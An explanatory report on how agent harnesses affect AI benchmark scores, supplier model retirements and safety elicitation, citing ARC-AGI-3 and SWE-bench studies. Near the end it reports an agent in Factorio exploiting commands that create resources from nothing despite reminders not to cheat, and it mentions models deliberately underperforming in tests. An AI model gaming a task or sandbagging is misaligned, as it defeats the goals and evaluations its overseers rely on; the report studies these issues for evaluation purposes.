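| Generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: announced 11 June 2026, shutdown 11 December |
| Specialised variant | 3 months | GPT-5.3 chat version: announced 8 May 2026, shutdown 10 August |
| Preview | Can be as short as 2 weeks | Computer-use preview: announced 22 April 2026, shutdown 23 July |

The version of GPT-5 in the table dates from August 2025, so customers will have had it for about 16 months when it shuts down. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 Sol to replace both GPT-5 and the older reasoning model o3, which shuts down on the same day. Some customers may be able to keep an old model for longer by arranging dedicated capacity.

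Suppliers retire tools as well as models. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would close its Agent Builder, its evaluation platform and its service for storing reusable prompts. Even a customer who had never fine-tuned a model could have to rebuild part of an agent. OpenAI advises customers to move stored prompts into their own code, where a later closure can't affect them.

An upgrade can also change behaviour that a customer relied on. For instance, the prompt that helped GPT-4 beat a specialised medical model included worked examples, but such examples lowered the score of the later o1-preview. OpenAI's notice periods are meant to give customers time to test for these changes. Customers can often delay an upgrade by choosing a model version identified by date, but only until the supplier retires it.

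Independent harnesses can also have technical problems. Anthropic attaches cryptographic signatures to its models' reasoning, and OpenClaw's handling of them crashed the session. Kirgis and colleagues had to add an automatic restart, which ran 14 times in one experiment and 5 in the other, and each restart lost some of the agent's context. They doubt that this changed the results, but they expect a supplier's own harness to have fewer such problems.

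Safeguards can hinder legitimate work. According to the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 sends cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A company that chose Opus 5.5 to find faults in its own software could therefore get an older model for that work. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. Better prompts are not a proper solution to such restrictions. A customer with a legitimate need has to ask the supplier for access, as Kirgis and colleagues did, or use another model.

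Suppliers also set prices. Recent changes have often helped customers (Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5), but the next one may not. A model with a lower price per token can also cost more per job if it uses more tokens.

The best protection is being able to switch suppliers. The refund shop can keep its instructions, tools, test cases and notes in its own files and try them on a second supplier's model from time to time. What an agent has learned can also be moved, at least when it is stored as text. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that lessons collected by agents with fixed weights also helped agents on other models, in both directions. A customer who needs one particular model to stay exactly as it is should choose an open-weight model and keep a copy.

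## What do scores with a harness say about the model?

A score shows roughly how well a model can do in one harness, on one set of tasks, within one budget. It doesn't show how well the model would do in a better harness, or how it compares with a model tested in a different one. This matters most in safety evaluation, because a model that fails a dangerous task today may succeed when someone builds a better harness.

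### Three meanings of capability

In symbols, a score is S(M, H, T, B), where M is the model, H the harness, T the set of tasks and B the budget in money, tokens or time. People who ask how capable a model is may want to know any of three things:

- **What does this product do?** A buyer needs the score of the model in the harness that comes with it.
- **What does the model do in a standard harness?** A researcher who ranks models runs them all in the same harness, so that only M varies.
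- **What is the most the model could do in any harness within a given budget?** This ceiling is the highest value of S over every harness that stays within B. A safety evaluator needs to know it, because people who misuse a model can choose their own harness.

The answers can put models in different orders, as these invented pass rates show. All the tests have the same budget.

| Model | In its seller's product | In a standard harness | Best score found in any harness |
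|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 58% | 74% |
| Model B | 66% | 63% | 70% |

Model A performs better than Model B as a product but worse in the standard harness, and both results are correct. The refund shop should choose A if it wants to buy a finished agent, but it has more reason to start with B if it plans to build its own simple harness.

The last column gives only lower bounds on the ceilings, because each test tries one harness and the best possible harness must do at least as well. A's ceiling is therefore at least 74% and B's at least 70%, but B's could still be higher. Further tests can raise these bounds but not lower them, since a bad result with one harness doesn't rule out a better result with another.

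The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, so even the lower bound may be too high. Evaluators should rerun the winning harness before relying on its score. The definition also needs a rule about what a harness may contain, because a harness with all the answers written into it would give every model a ceiling of 100%.

### The case for disclosing the harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper from May 2026 by Yunbei Zhang and colleagues, argues that scores on long tasks can't be used to compare models unless readers know the harness. The argument goes like this:

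1. The harness decides what the model sees, how errors reach it and when an attempt ends, so every score is a joint result of model and harness.
2. A change of harness can move a score by more than the gaps between leading models. GPT-5.4 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2 after an automated method rewrote its harness, while papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as progress in models.
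3. The same change helps some models more than others. Adding one search subagent reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro.
4. Adding benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because each has its own harness and the effects need not cancel out.

The paper therefore accepts two kinds of comparison. Researchers can run every model in one disclosed harness, or test a grid of at least two models in two harnesses and report how much the model and the harness each affect the score. It also proposes that every score come with a "harness card" listing the tools, limits, retry rules, checks and permissions.

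Its stronger claim is that, among models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. To test this, the researchers ran three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. Changing the harness moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance due to the harness was 7.8 times the variance due to the model.

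The study's design explains much of that ratio. The researchers chose models that were close together on a leaderboard, and their weakest harness could not even retry a failed tool call. They also found that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons, but every swap involved a lead of 2.5 points or less in at least one of the two harnesses, which could easily be chance with so few tasks and runs. As earlier sections showed, most capable models' scores differ by only a few points between well-made harnesses. That is still enough to reorder nearly equal models, so the case for disclosure holds.

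*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a common harness may suit one model better than another, for example if it happens to follow the tool conventions that one model was trained on.

Testing each model in its own developer's product doesn't reliably show how well the model can perform. Gorinova and colleagues list nine harnesses that ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. The model scored 79.8% in ForgeCode and 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code, the lowest of the nine.

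A powerful harness can also lower a weaker model's score. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), an untrained Qwen model solved 31 of 100 new puzzles in a plain loop but only 18 in Prime Agent, a more elaborate harness. After it was trained to imitate an expert, it solved 47 to 52. Part of what it learned was how to operate the harness. A ranking based only on Prime Agent would have understated what the untrained model could do.

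### ARC-AGI-3's rules on harnesses

Custom harnesses have been most disputed on ARC-AGI-3, the collection of grid games without instructions. Its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), barred custom harnesses from the official leaderboard. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools, and the official harness carried over only the model's own replies between turns. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

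The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, wants to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody prepared it for. It gave two reasons for the ban. First, developers can build a harness around particular games. To show this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human play. Second, developers can write in strategies or choose tools that suit this type of game. Scores then rise without any improvement on other kinds of task, and the benchmark measures the designers' intelligence as well as the model's.

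Custom harnesses have a separate community leaderboard, and most of its scores are self-reported. Three entries score 99% or more on the public games, but ARC Prize warned in the launch paper against treating such results as progress towards general intelligence.

The official harness lowered some models' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that keep GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from turn to turn and compact long conversations. With them, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the settings contain no information about the games.

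ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses and labels them separately. The Standard harness is the same for all developers and carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for preserving hidden reasoning and compacting conversations. ARC Prize still turns off extra tools, such as code execution and web search, by default.

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the two harnesses gave very different results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's unpublished games.

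| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each score comes from a single run, but chance can't plausibly explain gaps of 36 to 81 points. The Provider Adapter scored higher and also cost less. At the maximum setting, the full test cost $17,332 with it and $26,098 with the Standard harness.

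The Provider Adapter lets Astra keep its own reasoning but supplies no strategy for the games, so the ability to solve them must come largely from the model. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore draws the wrong contrast. A fairer complaint would be that nobody should compare Astra's 99.9% with another model's score in the Standard harness.

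### Claude Opus 5 in Prime Agent

A different harness produced an even larger jump for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the model's official score on 24 July as 30.2%, the highest of any model at the time. Twelve days later, Karten, Zhang and Thomas announced in *Prime Agent* that the same model had scored 95.5% in a harness built by their company, Prime Intellect.

Prime Agent gives the model a single tool, a Python session that stays open throughout the task. The model can use it to search its full history, write programs, save notes and start subagents. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in the accompanying paper, *Prime Agent*, that for ARC-AGI-3 the harness supplied only the connection to the games and a prompt, and the model worked out its own strategy. They adapted the prompt from PRO-LONG, another harness used on these games, so it may reflect some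 human experience with the benchmark.

The rise from 30% to 95.5% does not measure the harness's effect alone, because ARC Prize tests models on unpublished games, while outside teams normally have only the 25 public ones. The direction of the bias is unclear, since the launch paper described the public games as easier and ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder. Karten and colleagues say that their comparison does not isolate the harness's effect. When they ran Claude Code and Codex themselves, they got lower scores than the published ones, so they used the published scores for comparison.

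Prime Agent made much less difference elsewhere. On seven of nine tests with long inputs or long tasks, Opus 5's score in Prime Agent was within 2 points of its score in Claude Code. In a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, three other models got similar final results in Prime Agent and in other harnesses. Much of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 therefore probably comes from removing restrictions in the official test, rather than from Prime Agent making the model more capable in general.

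A result from Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, supports this reading. Its developers report that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the same minimal harness that their users run in ordinary products. They have a product to promote, but if the result holds, Opus 5 did not need Prime Agent's design to score this well.

### Whose ability does a custom harness show?

On one view, a custom harness shows its designer's ability. Lehmann and Vahdati argue that if a person has to study the failures and redesign the software for each new task, what improves is "the engineer's understanding, transferred into the system by hand". The harness that replays human games is the extreme case, since it would score just as well without a model.

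The opposing view is that a general harness is a legitimate tool, and that the model still deserves credit for its score, as an accountant does for work done in a spreadsheet. Human players remember their plans from one move to the next, and they would also struggle with these games if they forgot them. A harness that discards a model's reasoning after every move puts the model at that disadvantage.

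Both views are right about some harnesses, depending on what the harness adds. Keeping the model's reasoning restores something that human players already had. A Python session gives the model something they lacked. ARC Prize points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so it treats results in PRO-LONG, which provides such tools, as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A written strategy for grid games goes further, because a person has already done some of the thinking that the benchmark is meant to test.

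Some harnesses give the model a way of working rather than a solution, which makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. On their own, the agents matched good published methods, but they mostly made small adjustments to their first workable idea. Giving them optional access to research papers didn't change this.

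The agents explored more widely when the harness required them to cite, implement and adapt a published method at every step. The best method they found this way beat the published ones while using a tenth of the data. No person told the agents which methods to combine, so the solution was their own, but people had supplied the research process that led to it. A model that needs this help is less capable on its own than one that doesn't.

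### Testing the harness on unseen tasks

One way to find out how much task knowledge a harness contains is to freeze its design and test it on tasks its designers have never seen. If the harness contains solutions to particular games, its advantage should disappear on new games. If it contains strategies for grid games, the advantage should last on new games but disappear on other kinds of work. A harness that provides only general tools should help wherever those tools are useful.

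ARC Prize ran an early version of this test. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. One of them, the Duke harness, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but left it at 0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize concluded that success on seen games does not translate to unseen ones. However, neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked on, so the TR87 result is a success on an unseen game, and the evidence shows that transfer was erratic rather than absent.

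Lehmann and Vahdati found that harnesses that models built for themselves also gained less on new games than on the ones they had practised on. But human designers had a better result on the hidden games in ARC Prize's 2026 competition. The research group Tufa Labs won an early prize with a small open-source model that writes and runs Python, an approach that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) compares to the Duke harness. Tufa Labs then won the whole ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). A system designed for these games can therefore do well on new ones, but this doesn't show whether it would be useful for other work.

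The best evidence for the notebook view is GPT-6 Astra's result, because the Provider Adapter is not specific to the games and ARC Prize had kept the test games private. Results on public games, including those of Prime Agent and Strands Agents, are weaker evidence because the designers may have learned something from the games. NVIDIA started with a general harness that it had first used for software and processor code, but it then adapted the harness to the public games, so human knowledge of those games may have shaped it too.

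Saved notes also help only if the model using them can apply them. *Continual-ARC* tested whether notes and programs that a harness had saved from practice puzzles would help Qwen solve new puzzles built from the same basic operations. None of the methods gave a measurable gain, even when another model, GLM, had written all the notes with expert guidance and solved 98% of the practice puzzles.

### What safety evaluators have to find out

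Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. The test needs to measure the most that a determined user could get the model to do. Evaluators therefore try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation, using better prompts, tools or training. If elicitation falls short, the model can look safer than it is.

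A model's abilities can also grow after release without any new training. Opus 5's weights didn't change in the twelve days between its official score and the announcement of Prime Agent. If the test had measured a dangerous skill, an evaluator who relied on the first score would have badly underestimated what users could soon do. The supplier of a closed model can respond by restricting access, but a developer can't recall weights it has already published.

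Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early estimate of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed published results on five kinds of improvement: tool use, prompting, harness design, methods of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. They compared these by estimating how much more training computation would have produced the same rise in score. If a new prompt raises the score as much as multiplying the training computation by five would, its "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

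Most of the improvements had a gain of more than 5, and some of more than 20. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the gains applied to particular benchmarks, often ones chosen by the method's inventors. A gain of 20 on one benchmark therefore does not imply the same gain in general.

Later measurements range from no clear gain, in METR's comparison of coding products with its own harnesses, to a tripled score between OpenAI's two settings. Neither study measured training computation, so they can't confirm or refute the 2023 estimate. They do suggest that gains are largest when the first harness lacked something the model needed, and an evaluator may not realise it was missing until someone supplies it.

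The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for at least state-of-the-art elicitation when developers test models that could pose systemic risks. The elicitation should match what realistic misusers could achieve and the tools that the model will have in use. Developers should also guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests. If new tools or more computation during use materially change what a model can do, they have to update their risk report. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act.

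The laboratories' own frameworks make similar commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for tests with the best available harnesses, the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, counting in months because Anthropic had no better measure of how much those methods add. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to repeat tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

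Even under these rules, a score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, but evaluators can judge how much too low it may be. They can test several harnesses and budgets, and check whether the score is still rising at the largest budget. They can also read the failed trajectories. If a model failed because the harness discarded its plan, a better harness would probably raise the score. A large gain is less likely, though still possible, if the model had everything it needed and misunderstood the problem. A developer can then leave a margin between the highest score it has measured and the level it considers dangerous.

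Evaluators also have to check that a high score reflects the skill they meant to measure. In one of Karten and colleagues' tests, an agent playing the factory-building game Factorio found commands that created resources out of nothing and used them despite reminders not to cheat. Prime Agent's memory then stored the trick as a reusable skill. A score achieved this way overstates the agent's skill at running a factory, although the ability to find such loopholes may matter more to a safety evaluator.
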